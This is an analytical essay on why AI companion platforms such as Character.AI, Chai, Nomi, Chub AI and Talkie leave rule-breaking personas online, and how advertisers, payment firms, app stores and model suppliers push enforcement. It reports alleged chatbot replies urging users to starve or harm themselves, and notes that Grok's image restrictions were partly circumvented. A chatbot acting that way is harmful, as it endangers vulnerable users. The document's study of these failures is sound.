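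If a popular persona that breaks the rules stays up for months, the cost of review is a poor explanation. Managers may never have thought to sort the review queue by popularity, which would be careless but not a decision to protect the persona. An auditor can rule out this oversight by sending the company a list of its most used rule-breaking personas and seeing whether it acts.

### Does it hide violators, or change its rules with the business?

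A company that hides a persona has already found it, so the cost of detection can't explain why the persona is still available. Chai told eSafety that when its software flagged a character as inappropriate for children, the company removed the character from its public Discovery Feed and default search. This sounds like demotion, which keeps much of the engagement. Suppose a persona gets 20 million messages a month, and after demotion it gains no new users and loses a tenth of its existing ones each month. It would still receive about 144 million messages over the next year, 60% of what it would have received without demotion.

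But a character can be unsuitable for children and still comply with the rules for adults, so hiding it could be a sensible precaution, though a weak one at Chai, which took no action against users it found to be under its minimum age. The test works better on personas that break a rule for everyone. An audit's daily checks would show how long the platform keeps these personas hidden but open. If it does so for months, rather than the few days a moderator needs to decide, it looks more like a way to keep existing users.

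Mild penalties for users can also help show whether a platform cannot enforce its rules or chooses not to. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate child sexual exploitation material. It had detected the behaviour, so inability can't explain the short suspension, which eSafety did not consider appropriate for unlawful material. Character.AI banned or suspended users when new material of this kind appeared in its model's replies, but not when it detected references to such material in their prompts. This may be defensible because a filter that misreads one message could get an innocent person banned, but the company could have reduced that risk by having a moderator check the message first.

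A rule that changes when the company's finances change is stronger evidence that the platform is choosing not to enforce it, because the difficulty of enforcement usually stays the same. The Information, a technology news site, reports that Character.AI employees were worried about its products' effect on children around the time of the company's $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google in August 2024. In September, the interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told staff that a slowdown in user growth was partly due to the start of the school year. Some of the chatbots had become popular with teenagers for romantic role-play.

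Managers therefore knew that growth depended partly on young people. This gave them a motive to be lenient towards romantic personas, but it doesn't show that they changed any rule because of the deal. A litigator should ask for dated copies of the moderation rules and filter settings from before and after August 2024 to see whether they became looser or stricter.

Character.AI's public changes closely followed lawsuits. It published new safety measures on 22 October 2024, the day Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. It announced more on 12 December, three days after two Texas families sued. The company had probably prepared some of these measures earlier, and a platform that had neglected the problem would also act once it expected a higher penalty. The timing shows that lawsuits affect enforcement, but not whether the company had neglected the problem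 or knowingly tolerated it.

The sale of Character.AI offers a better chance to run this test. Forty attorneys general have warned the bankruptcy court that the company's limits on minors are incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). An auditor should save the current rules and measure removal rates before the new owner takes over, then measure the rates again a few months later. If the new owner has the same software and a similar number of moderators but removes fewer popular violators, the difference probably comes from its priorities.

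### What Kentucky alleges Character.AI knew

What a platform knew matters because it can't claim that it was unable to find a persona someone had already reported. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 with many passages of its complaint redacted, and filed an unredacted version on 7 October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes the new allegations, which the state still has to prove. They include chatbots that in 2025 urged a user who was unhappy with their appearance to starve and encouraged another who was thinking about self-harm.

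Three of the allegations concern complaints that reached the company:

- On 20 January 2025, a reporter emailed about a marketing email she had received. This appears to be Futurism's inquiry about the Belgrade persona.
- On 14 March 2025, a user told the help centre that a chatbot had become aggressive and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. The help centre sent an automated reply promising to look into it.
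- On 8 June 2025, a minor submitted another complaint.

The Kentucky Attorney General also alleges that the company called its platform safe "despite knowing of widespread instances" of harmful chats with minors, kept information about the risks from the public, and created new characters in response to demand and market trends. If the last allegation is true, the company's staff were already studying which personas were popular and could have used the same data to decide which ones to review first.

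In the bankruptcy case, the attorneys general similarly accused the company of marketing its product as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Their notice reserves the states' right to object to a sale and is not a lawsuit.

Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the unredacted complaint. It has said that it prioritises its users' safety, and it gave a similar statement to *60 Minutes* in December 2025. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried the platform after the new details came out and could not reproduce the behaviour. We can infer little from this about 2025, because the company has since added crisis tools and stopped open-ended chats for minors.

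The circumstances of the quoted chats are also unclear, so we can't tell whether the persona's author, the model or the user's steering was at fault. The complaints would prove that the company had received warnings, but not that it left the personas up or did so for money. An automated reply to a message about suicide seems more like neglect than a decision to protect a popular character.

### Results for four platforms

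The tests give two different results for Character.AI. The company deleted far more valuable characters when a studio complained, so its failure to remove killer personas is due to neglect rather than inability.

Character.AI's handling of therapist personas looks more like a choice not to enforce its rules. In December 2024, it chose to strengthen the disclaimers on characters that call themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors rather than ban them, according to the Kentucky Attorney General. In January 2026, seven months after consumer groups complained to regulators, the five popular ones that Hengesbach and Winters tested were still available. A search for "psychiatrist" would have found some of them, and reviewing all five would have cost about $30.

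The company may have believed that a disclaimer was enough, and each persona brought in little money. Deliberate tolerance is therefore only the more likely explanation until someone finds out how many users came to the platform for its therapist personas.

Chub AI was able to enforce its rules, but it is unclear whether it chose not to out of neglect or tolerance. Its terms banned child sexual exploitation material, yet in January 2025 Graphika found about 11,000 personas on the platform that sexualised minors. Chub AI told eSafety that it had blocked all explicit companions for Australian users from July 2025, so it could identify such companions. Before it left Australia, it also showed users there who searched for some companions a message advising them to use a VPN, which can disguise a user's location.

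A moderator who spent two minutes on each of those personas, reading only its label and description, could review them all in about 370 hours, for $11,000. That cost could be enough to explain neglect by a company with no moderators and little fear of a fine. If these personas attracted a large share of Chub AI's users, tolerance would be a better explanation, but there are no public figures on their use.

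Nomi has no public catalogue, so the tests apply only to its own safeguards. It did not check prompts on a third of its models for new child sexual exploitation material. After the period the regulator asked about, it added a hidden instruction to every companion to refuse requests for such material. Nomi made that change with only seven people, so its earlier failure to do so was probably neglect.

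It is unclear whether Chai could not enforce its rules or chose not to. It had some staff, and it used software to find and hide unsuitable characters. But it confirmed only 540 user reports in three months, about one for every 18,500 users, compared with one for every 3,750 at Character.AI. Chai may have fewer violations, or its users may have found it harder to report them. It has since upgraded its reporting system. The most useful record to request would be a list of the characters Chai has hidden, with the rule each one broke, if any, and the number of messages it received after it was hidden.

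## When advertisers and subscribers push a platform to enforce

A company that can enforce its rules still needs a reason to, and its customers can provide one. In the keep-up condition, an advertiser that leaves over a persona adds to the penalty F. Users can push for or against enforcement. Some subscribe because of a violating persona, which raises v. Others would use the service more if the persona were removed, and s becomes negative if removal brings in more engagement than it drives away.

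Economists have modelled the pressure that advertisers and subscribers put on social networks to enforce their rules. The results need adjusting for companion platforms, where each user talks privately to one character.

### Adverts, subscriptions and the audience

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, compare a platform that sells adverts with one that charges its users. Every user in their model both posts and reads. Users' levels of extremeness, x, are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each user posts at their own level. A user gets a benefit of αx from posting, so extreme users enjoy it most. Reading is worth v, minus a loss for every post more extreme than the user's own.

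The platform chooses a cut-off y and deletes everything above it, and the authors of the deleted posts leave. The benefit of joining for a user at x is then:

U(x) = αx + v − (y² − x²) / 2

Advertisers pay a fixed amount per user, so the advertising platform wants the largest possible audience. Lowering y, the cut-off for deletion, loses some extreme users and attracts some mild ones. For each user lost, the platform gains y / √(α² + y² − 2v) new ones, where α measures how much people care about posting. This ratio is above one whenever α is below √(2v), and the platform then keeps lowering the cut-off until even the mildest user joins, at y = √(2v). If α is higher, no cut-off enlarges the audience, so the platform deletes nothing.

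A subscription platform is less likely to moderate than an advertising platform, because its fee has already driven away the mild users who would benefit most. If it does moderate, it does so more strictly. The mildest user gets nothing from posting and joins only if the benefit of reading exceeds the fee, so the platform has to offer milder content. Its best cut-off is √(2v/3), compared with √(2v) for the advertising platform.

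Suppose α is 0.3 and treat a persona as a post with an extremeness of 0.85. The table shows what each platform does at two values of v, with money in the model's own units:

| Value of reading (v) | Income | If it deletes nothing | If it uses its best cut-off | Persona at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | Adverts | 45% of people join | Cut-off 0.60, 60% join | Removed |
| 0.18 | Subscriptions | 21% join, revenue 0.048 | Cut-off 0.35, 35% join, revenue 0.042 | Stays up |
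| 0.405 | Adverts | 77% join | Cut-off 0.90, 90% join | Stays up |
| 0.405 | Subscriptions | 34% join, revenue 0.109 | Cut-off 0.52, 52% join, revenue 0.140 | Removed |

When v is 0.18, the subscription platform earns the most by charging a high fee to the most extreme fifth of users. The persona's author is one of them, so the platform keeps the persona. The advertising platform needs the mild users and removes the persona to get them. Raising v to 0.405 reverses both decisions. Users now tolerate more, so the advertising platform can keep the persona. The subscription platform can sell to half of all users at a lower fee, but only if it removes the persona.

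Liu and colleagues checked their predictions against 103 social media platforms. Only two did not moderate at all, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Platforms that relied on advertising tended to have less restrictive policies. This fits the model, but the researchers compared written policies. Companion platforms often have strict rules that they don't enforce, so the same comparison would be of little use for them.

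The model also suggests that an advertising platform may gain nothing from a more accurate filter, because better filtering can shrink its audience, while a subscription platform always gains from one. When an advertising platform blames its software for missing violators, an investigator should therefore ask what it has spent on improving the software.

The assumption that everyone reads everything fits companion platforms worst. A companion user chooses a persona and may never see the others, except on the home page or in search results. In Liu and colleagues' model, the platform never moderates if users mind only how much more extreme a post is than their own. Companion users probably mind even less, because they can avoid personas they dislike. A platform that wants to reassure mild users can therefore hide a violating persona from them without losing the users who already talk to it.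 In this model, users' distaste gives a companion platform a reason to demote the persona but hardly any reason to delete it.

### Advertisers who fear for their brands

Advertisers in that model do not care what surrounds their adverts. Madio and Quinn (2025), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, study advertisers who do. Their platform is free to use and earns only from adverts. It chooses a price for adverts, P, and the share of unsafe content to remove, m. With a advertisers and n users, the benefits of joining are:

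User: u + φ × (1 − m) − γ × a

Advertiser: r × n − λ × (1 − m) − P

Here u is the value of the safe content, γ is the annoyance of each advert, r is what an advertiser earns per user, and λ is the advertiser's loss from appearing on a platform full of unsafe content. Users' taste for unsafe content is φ, which is positive if they like it and negative if they dislike it.

Removing slightly more unsafe content reduces each advertiser's loss in proportion to λ. If users like the content, removing it also drives some of them away, which costs the advertiser an amount proportional to r × φ. Advertisers therefore want more moderation only if λ is greater than r × φ. Otherwise the platform removes nothing, because its advertisers prefer the larger audience. If users also dislike unsafe content, φ is negative and both groups want more moderation.

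Moderation costs the platform c × m² / 2, so it usually stops before removing everything:

m = (λ − rφ) × (r(u + φ) − λ) / (2c(γr + 1) − (λ − rφ)²)

Madio and Quinn illustrate this with u and r at 0.9, γ at 0.5 and users who slightly like unsafe content (φ = 0.05). A platform removes nothing if its advertisers have a λ of 0.03, which is below r × φ (0.045). If λ is 0.3, it removes 27% of unsafe content when c is 0.2 and 10% when c is 0.5.

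Moderation does not always increase as advertisers become more frightened. When c is 0.5, the share removed peaks at about 13%, with λ near 0.5, and then falls as λ rises. Beyond that point, reassuring advertisers would cost the platform more than they would pay, so it cuts both its prices and its moderation.

The researchers also compared the platform's choice with the level of moderation that would be best for everyone, ignoring any pleasure that users take in unsafe content. The platform moderates too little when users and advertisers both strongly dislike the content, because removing more would attract more adverts, which annoy users. It moderates too much when users hardly care and advertisers stand to lose a lot. When users like the content, the platform moderates too little if advertisers stand to lose a modest amount and too much if they stand to lose a lot. Counting users' pleasure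 as a benefit makes excessive moderation more common.

Romantic and violent personas probably belong to the case where tastes conflict, since their users seek them out. The model doesn't cover plainly illegal content, such as a persona that sexualises children, for which removal is the only acceptable response.

A tax on advertising revenue always leads to less moderation, because it reduces what a platform gains by pleasing advertisers. A legal minimum level of moderation benefits advertisers, but users see more adverts, and users who like the unsafe content are worse off.

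### Who pays companion platforms

Most companion platforms have few advertisers to lose. Adult-oriented services get most of their revenue from users, who spent $162.8 million on 214 romantic and adult companion apps in the first half of 2026, according to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026). This reliance on user payments seems to match Liu and colleagues' prediction that subscription platforms will have either the most extreme content or the least. But the cause may run the other way, since a site full of sexual personas may charge users because ordinary advertisers would refuse it.

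Subscribers rarely seem to demand stricter rules from AI companion platforms. When Replika removed erotic role-play, its existing users pushed it to restore the feature. But a platform can tighten its rules and still earn more from subscriptions. Character.AI's subscription revenue rose from about $0.6 million a month in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, a period in which the company ended open-ended chat for minors and tightened its filters. The company credits marketing for part of that rise, so the figures don't show that subscribers liked the stricter rules.

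Fewer than 5% of companion users pay, according to research by Deepsee.io, which checks the quality of advertising space. That gives companion platforms a strong reason to sell adverts to everyone else. Character.AI added in-app purchases in early 2026, as Bot Mutiny reports, but nearly half its revenue came from adverts by August. Advertisers could in principle have put real pressure on it.

Some brands dealt directly with Character.AI. Sacra lists Yelp and Webtoon among the companies whose adverts appeared in its social feed. Harrison Dupré, in *Character.AI Is Seeking Partnerships with Media Brands*, reports that the company hired a former Snap executive to recruit media partners while it faced two lawsuits over harm to minors. Such a partner has a contract with the company and someone to contact there, and the public can see the connection.

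Character.AI sold the rest of its advertising through several ad networks, which place adverts for many clients across many apps, and in March 2026 it agreed new revenue-sharing terms with one large provider, according to Rijo. A brand that buys space through a network may not know that its advert has appeared on a companion app.

### What an advertiser can see

Ad networks sort apps by information that developers supply, much of which is misleading. Deepsee.io examined 4,346 companion apps and found that 2,589 (60%) had a store age rating that made them accessible to minors. On Apple's store, 1,058 had the 4+ rating, meant for apps with nothing objectionable. One "girlfriend" app had the technical identifier of a QR-code scanner. An advertiser that blocks adult apps would still pay for space on many of these apps.

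An advertiser that knows which app its adverts run on still doesn't know which conversations they appear in. Anyone can play a YouTube video and see which advert comes before it. On a companion platform, an advert may appear during a private chat in which the persona threatens the user, and only that user sees the two together. Madio and Quinn assume that an advertiser's loss doesn't depend on how many people use the platform, as when a scandal spreads well beyond its users. This assumption fits companion platforms well, except that the loss is close to zero until somebody publishes a screenshot.

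New advertising technology could change this. Kontext, a start-up that raised $10 million in April 2025, places adverts inside AI conversations according to their content, and the advertising firm PubMatic began selling that space to its clients in December 2025. Software that matches adverts to a conversation has to process the conversation first, so it could also check whether the persona is encouraging self-harm and, if so, withhold the advert. The platform could use the results to find violators, and would then find it hard to argue that detection is too expensive.

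The software also makes chats more valuable. Meta already uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise adverts, according to the market research firm EMARKETER. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the sale of Character.AI depends on a court order that would move users' chats to the buyer without further consent. If the buyer used those chats for advertising, v would rise for all popular personas, including those that violate the rules.

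### Has any advertiser left?

No advertiser appears to have publicly withdrawn from a companion platform over its personas. Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters, but on copyright grounds, and later bid to license some of the company's technology.

Some advertisers may have withdrawn quietly. *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's first bankruptcy filings name no advertisers. The filings state that advertising partners paid into a single bank account. A litigator who obtained the account's statements could see which partners stopped paying and compare the dates with news stories about particular personas. If most of the money came through ad networks, the litigator would also need the networks' records.

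Many brands may have stayed away from AI companion platforms. EMARKETER advised advertisers not to invest in AI companions without "heightened caution", citing a lawsuit over a user's suicide and an investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Brands that have never advertised on a platform can't threaten to leave. Their absence also gives the company no particular reason to remove personas that break the rules, because it lowers revenue from every persona.

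Character.AI's record suggests that advertisers put little pressure on it to enforce its rules. Its advertising revenue rose fivefold during the months when Hengesbach and Winters found popular therapist personas and Futurism found personas of real killers. The company did tighten its filters and age checks, but 404 Media attributes its changes to new regulation and the cost of running AI. Ending open-ended chat for minors could even make young people harder for advertisers to reach, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

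### What happened at YouTube and X

Advertisers have put far more pressure on social networks, with mixed results. In 2017, after *The Times* of London reported that adverts were running beside extremist videos on YouTube, companies including AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson suspended their spending. YouTube's owner, Google, was large enough to absorb the loss, and its total advertising revenue still grew by about a fifth that year. But YouTube gave advertisers more control over where their adverts ran, and from early 2018 it allowed adverts only on channels with at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. Procter & Gamble returned in 2018 after about a year away, buying space only on channels it had approved.

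Much of YouTube's response kept adverts off risky videos but left the videos up. The same policy would have a different effect on a companion platform because each reply costs money to compute. At the 2026 rates estimated earlier, removing adverts from a risky persona would cut revenue per thousand Character.AI messages from 18 cents to about 10, while answering them would cost 23 cents. The company would then lose more on each free user of the persona, which would give it a reason to delete the persona.

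A platform could also restrict a violating persona to subscribers, which would keep it available and make it profitable again. Creators have made a similar shift. Madio and Quinn cite research by Andres and colleagues, who found that YouTube's stricter policy led creators to put more effort into Patreon, where fans pay them directly. An auditor who finds that a violating persona has disappeared for free accounts should therefore check whether a paying account can still open it.

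X, formerly Twitter, reacted differently. After Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and promised looser moderation, the media-buying company GroupM classified it as "high-risk" and luxury brands such as Balenciaga paused their adverts or left, as Madio and Quinn recount. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Later that year, Apple, Disney and IBM suspended their spending after the campaign group Media Matters published screenshots of adverts beside pro-Nazi posts and Musk endorsed a post widely condemned as antisemitic. Some returned with smaller budgets. X did not restore its old rules, so even a large loss may not change the policy of an owner who can afford it and dislikes moderation.

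X also sued Media Matters, accusing the group of engineering the pairings in its screenshots. In August 2024 it sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several of its members, claiming they had organised an illegal boycott through a brand-safety group called GARM. The federation closed GARM within days and said the allegations had drained its resources. In June 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival IPG on the condition that it would not steer clients' money away from publishers because of their political views.

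A company can still refuse on its own to advertise on any platform. But advertisers now have good reason to avoid acting together, or even sharing a list of risky platforms. That matters more for companion platforms than it did for YouTube, because each brand spends little there and has little influence alone. The FTC's condition concerns political views, so it should not prevent an agency from warning clients about personas that encourage suicide, though a cautious agency might still say nothing.

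### When advertiser pressure should work

Advertiser pressure is most likely to work where adverts bring in a large share of revenue and the platform can't easily replace advertisers who leave. By 2026, adverts brought in a large share of Character.AI's revenue. Whether it could easily replace advertisers depends on who they were. A mobile game company that pays for each download may care little about what its adverts appear beside and would readily buy the space a departing brand gave up.

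Losing advertisers can cost a platform far more than a persona earns. Suppose a news story names an advertiser whose adverts run beside the jealous-boyfriend persona, and Character.AI loses a fifth of its $2.5 million monthly advertising revenue for six months, or $3 million in total. The persona was worth at most about $1,360 a month to the platform, so removing it would make financial sense if the chance of such a loss were more than about 1 in 2,200 each month.

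That chance depends on how many other violators there are. Suppose reporters publish one such story a month, choosing at random among 1,000 popular violators. Each persona has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen and an expected cost of $3,000 a month, so the platform removes the jealous boyfriend. If there are 10,000 popular violators, the expected cost drops to $300 and the persona stays up. A platform can therefore have little reason to remove any one violator when there are many, but a strong reason when few are left.

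Rule-breaking personas that few people use should be the easiest to get a platform to remove, at least when a keyword search can find them. A school-shooter persona brings in almost no revenue, so even a 1 in 12 million monthly chance of losing $3 million would justify spending $0.25 a month to review it. If such personas stay up on a platform that depends on advertising, its managers probably don't expect advertisers to ever find out.

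Advertisers also need a way to find out about violations, and they can ask for one. A brand could follow Procter & Gamble's example and buy space only beside personas that a moderator has reviewed. On the earlier estimates, reviewing the most used personas would be cheap. The brand could also require the platform to report any persona that breaks the rules after the brand's adverts have appeared beside it. Character.AI would have struggled to offer this by October 2026, when, Rijo reports, it had 18 employees left, six of them on its safety team.

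Pressure to enforce is weakest when users come to a platform for content that breaks its rules. Madio and Quinn's model represents this case with a high value of φ, and advertisers who want to reach those users then prefer less moderation. A brand that sells to fans of dark romance may be content for personas that break the rules to stay up, as long as nobody associates the brand with them.

An auditor can test directly whether advertisers affect enforcement. The auditor opens violating personas from a free adult account and records each advert that appears and how many sessions it took to find it. The session count helps the auditor respond if the platform later claims that the pairing was forced, as X claimed about Media Matters. The auditor then reports all the personas, as in an ordinary removal audit, but sends the recordings to the advertisers for only a random half. If the platform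 removes more of that half than of the other half within 30 days, the advertisers probably caused the difference. The auditor should also check which adverts still run beside the remaining personas, because a brand may leave without telling anyone.

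## When app stores, payment firms and model suppliers can force enforcement

When an advertiser leaves, a platform loses part of its income. A gatekeeper is a firm the platform can't easily do without, such as an app store, a card network or the company that supplies its language model. A platform that loses a gatekeeper can lose nearly all its income or its route to new users. This makes F in the keep-up condition so large that even a small q can outweigh a popular persona.

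The jealous-boyfriend persona discussed earlier is worth at most about $1,360 a month, so the risk of losing some advertisers justified removing it only if the monthly chance was above about 1 in 2,200. Subscriptions bring in $2.8 million a month, so six months without card payments could cost $16.8 million, which lowers the break-even chance to about 1 in 12,000. Losing the whole business would cost $1 billion at the investors' valuation used to estimate the $1,360, so a monthly chance of 1 in 735,000 would justify deleting the persona.

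But gatekeepers punish the whole platform. If 10,000 personas break the same rule, deleting only the jealous boyfriend hardly changes the chance that an app store removes the app, while removing the whole category lowers it much more. A platform that takes the threat seriously will therefore tend to ban or hide a category all at once, including its popular personas, and an audit of that category would find a removal gap close to zero.

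### Payment firms

A card payment passes through a processor such as Stripe, a bank, and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, and any of them can refuse the seller's business. In December 2020, after *The New York Times* reported that Pornhub hosted videos of rape and child abuse, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments to the site. Within days Pornhub deleted most of its catalogue, removing every video from an unverified uploader regardless of popularity.

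Mastercard also has special rules for adult sites, which the American Civil Liberties Union objects to in its *Mastercard Complaint* (2023). Processors must register each site and certify that it can take down violating content. The site must send Mastercard a monthly report and give it log-in access on request. These rules raise q as well as F. With such access to a companion platform, a card network could probably read the persona definitions that outside auditors can't see.

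Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, tightened its content rules in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. It first banned content depicting incest, self-harm and some fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still allowed content that imitated real people, but made it harder to find and stopped creators earning money from it. Despite these changes, Civitai announced on 20 May that card payments would stop on 23 May, and its card processor left a day early, according to the site's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025*. Civitai then banned models of real people altogether, and attributed the decision partly to new laws.

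In October, Civitai (2025) opened a separate site that hosts safe-for-work images and accepts cards, and kept the original for adult material. A companion platform could split the same way, so an auditor who finds a clean catalogue should check whether the company runs a second site.

The campaign against online game shops moved faster. On 11 July 2025, Collective Shout, an Australian anti-pornography group, asked PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment firms to stop serving gaming platforms that hosted games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Four days later, Steam, the largest shop for PC games, tightened its rules on adult content, according to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*. Rascal's *Itch.io delists games under pressure from payment processors* reports that Valve, which owns Steam, cited pressure from payment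 firms as a significant reason.

A smaller shop, itch.io, hid all its adult pages from browsing and search without warning their creators. It explained why in *Update on NSFW content* (2025). Steam approves every page before it appears, so it could pick out particular games. Itch.io lets anyone publish, had more than 2 million pages, and did not trust its users' tags to identify the offending ones. It also said it was too small to "push back". It began returning adult pages to its listings on 31 July.

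Companion platforms with user-written personas are closer to itch.io than to Steam. If a payment firm complains about a few incest personas, a small platform may hide thousands of lawful romance personas because it can't quickly tell the two apart. A platform that has already reviewed its most used personas could respond more precisely.

No payment firm appears to have publicly cut off a companion platform in 2025 or 2026, but payment firms' rules already apply to these services. Storychat, a character-chat service, tells users that it follows payment processors' requirements as well as app-store policies. Under its *Prohibited Content* rules, Segpay, a processor that serves adult sites, bans content suggesting incest between biological relatives. The incest-themed characters on Linky's opening screen could break a rule like that. Segpay also forbids user uploads on AI sites. If that covers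 written personas, most companion platforms could not use Segpay.

Payment firms also underenforce their own rules. 404 Media found Stripe processing payments for sites that sold non-consensual AI pornography, although Stripe bars sex work. Processors handle so many sellers that a small companion site may go unnoticed until a campaigner or reporter names it.

### App stores and age ratings

Apple removed the companion platform Talkie from its App Store worldwide in November 2026, even though Talkie had about 11 million monthly users. ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had heard from parents in Australia and the United States who had found sexual and abusive conversations between their children and Talkie's characters. Apple took the app down after the reporters asked it for comment, and gave sexual content as the reason, according to IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie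 from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026).

Apple's removal of Talkie did not shut it down completely. Faisal (2026), in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*, reports that the website and the copies already on people's iPhones kept working. Talkie also stayed on Google Play, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times. The app can therefore keep much of its existing use for months, as a demoted persona can.

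Talkie's owner, the Chinese company MiniMax, can also absorb the loss better than it once could. Talkie and its Chinese version brought in more than 60% of MiniMax's income in 2024, but the company has since turned towards AI for businesses, as ChinaTechNews' *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally* (2026) explains.

App stores also influence who can download an app through its age rating, which developers largely determine themselves by answering a questionnaire. Reuters' *Apple Pulls MiniMax AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026) gives Talkie's rating as 18+ on both the App Store and Google Play, depending on the country, but Kowalski's *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store* (2026) found that Google Play still rated it Teen in the United States on 28 November. Talkie's own minimum age was 14 or 16, depending on the country, and users stated their own age. An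 auditor should therefore save each country's store listing along with the platform's terms, to check for contradictions such as an 18+ rating on an app that admits 16-year-olds.

Australian codes that took full effect on 9 March 2026 require app stores to rate apps appropriately and take steps to stop under-18s downloading those rated R18+. Companion chatbots that can produce sexually explicit, very violent or self-harm material must confirm that a user is an adult before showing it. A company that breaches a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million) per breach, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*.

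A week before the deadline, Australia's regulator said it might act against "gatekeeper services" such as app stores and search engines, according to The Star's *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026). Reuters had found that more than half of the AI services it reviewed had not publicly announced any steps to comply. Apple declined to comment on the warning, but 9to5Mac notes that the company had been introducing age safeguards across its products.

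App stores themselves face penalties under the codes. Apple's standard commission on subscriptions is 30%, so even if it handled every Character.AI subscription worldwide, it would earn at most $840,000 a month from them. A single maximum penalty would exceed three years of that income. But the codes mostly govern minors' access, so a platform can comply by checking ages and still let adults use a persona that breaks the platform's own rules.

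### Whether app stores are lenient to popular apps

X and its chatbot Grok tested Apple's and Google's willingness to enforce their app store rules. In January 2026, X users were using Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. On 9 January, three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove both apps immediately and asked for a response by the 23rd. They argued that inaction would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that app stores are safer than direct downloads, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Apple, Google Pressured to Ban Musk's X, Grok Apps*.

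Neither company removed the apps, and neither published a reply. Apple did write to the senators on 30 January, in a letter that NBC News later obtained and The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes. Apple had found that both apps broke its guidelines and demanded a plan to moderate their content. It rejected the first update as insufficient, then accepted changes to X but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. It later approved a new version of Grok. The developer, xAI, meanwhile limited image editing to paying subscribers and blocked some edits of real people, though NBC News found ways around some of the restrictions.

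Apple's private threat therefore seems to have produced real changes, but X and Grok got several chances and stayed available throughout. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* raises the suspicion that Apple and Google go easy on rich companies with large audiences. Talkie's removal looks harsher, but romantic characters were a large part of that app, whereas xAI could restrict a single image feature. To compare the two cases properly, a regulator could ask Apple how many warnings each developer received and how long each app stayed up after the first complaint.

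Apple was also slow to act on apps with far smaller audiences than X. In January 2026, investigators found dozens of "nudify" apps in Apple's and Google's stores. These apps turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Pal (2026), in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, reports that Apple removed several in July, after it faced legal action for allegedly letting them stay. Apple more likely neglected these apps than chose to tolerate them, since each probably earned it little.

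### Model suppliers

Some platforms rent a language model from a supplier. They send each chat to the supplier's computers and receive the reply, so the supplier can check the text for breaches of its terms. The supplier can forbid sexual role-play, for example, and disconnect a platform that allows it.

OpenAI tried to force enforcement on JanitorAI, which used its models. The site opened in June 2023 and reached a million users in 17 days, according to Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends*. In July, OpenAI sent its owners a cease-and-desist letter, and the founder, Jan Zoltkowski, decided to build his own model. Losing its supplier did not stop JanitorAI's growth, and it now has more visits than any other platform that Wei and colleagues counted.

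Open-weight models have made such a switch much easier. Anyone can download one and run it on their own or rented computers, where its developer can't see the chats or turn it off. The licence may still forbid some uses, but the developer is unlikely to discover a breach.

JanitorAI users can choose the model supplier themselves. The payment service PayPerQ publishes instructions for connecting the site to a range of models with different content policies. A supplier that objects to a chat can disconnect only that customer, not the whole platform. The platform pays nothing to generate the replies, which raises v for every persona, including those that break the rules.

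Computing suppliers can still intervene. OctoML, which generated images for Civitai, imposed its own content filter after a 404 Media investigation. Civitai began looking for a replacement and soon announced that it had found a possible one. A platform can probably replace a computing supplier much faster than a card network, because many suppliers offer much the same service.

### Objections to enforcement by gatekeepers

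Payment firms can end up deciding which lawful fiction adults may read or write. Fansly, a subscription site for adult creators, effectively banned furries (characters that are part human and part animal). 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that Fansly said payment processors classed some of this content as simulated bestiality. Segpay, a payment processor, extends its ban on bestiality to aliens and mythological creatures. On a companion platform, such a rule could remove thousands of vampire and werewolf romances that break neither the law nor the platform's own terms.

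The rules are also vague, and sellers may struggle to find out who made them. Mastercard's June 2025 rules, quoted by ccstartup, let it restrict any transaction that, "in the sole discretion" of the company, may damage its goodwill. Mastercard later denied requiring restrictions on game shops, while Stripe pointed to its banking partners. Some Stripe representatives told callers that it barred LGBTQ content. Stripe called this "totally wrong" in Aftermath's *Stripe Says Support Team Reps Were 'Totally Wrong' About LGBTQ Content Ban*.

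Developers have few ways to appeal. In *Our App Store Rejection Appeal*, Chuck says Apple terminated the developer account of his company, Mavtao, after its app DreamGF AI Girlfriend had compliance problems. The company says it also lost access for its other apps, including a popular song maker. This is only the developer's account, but a penalty covering a company's whole business can easily be out of proportion to one app's faults.

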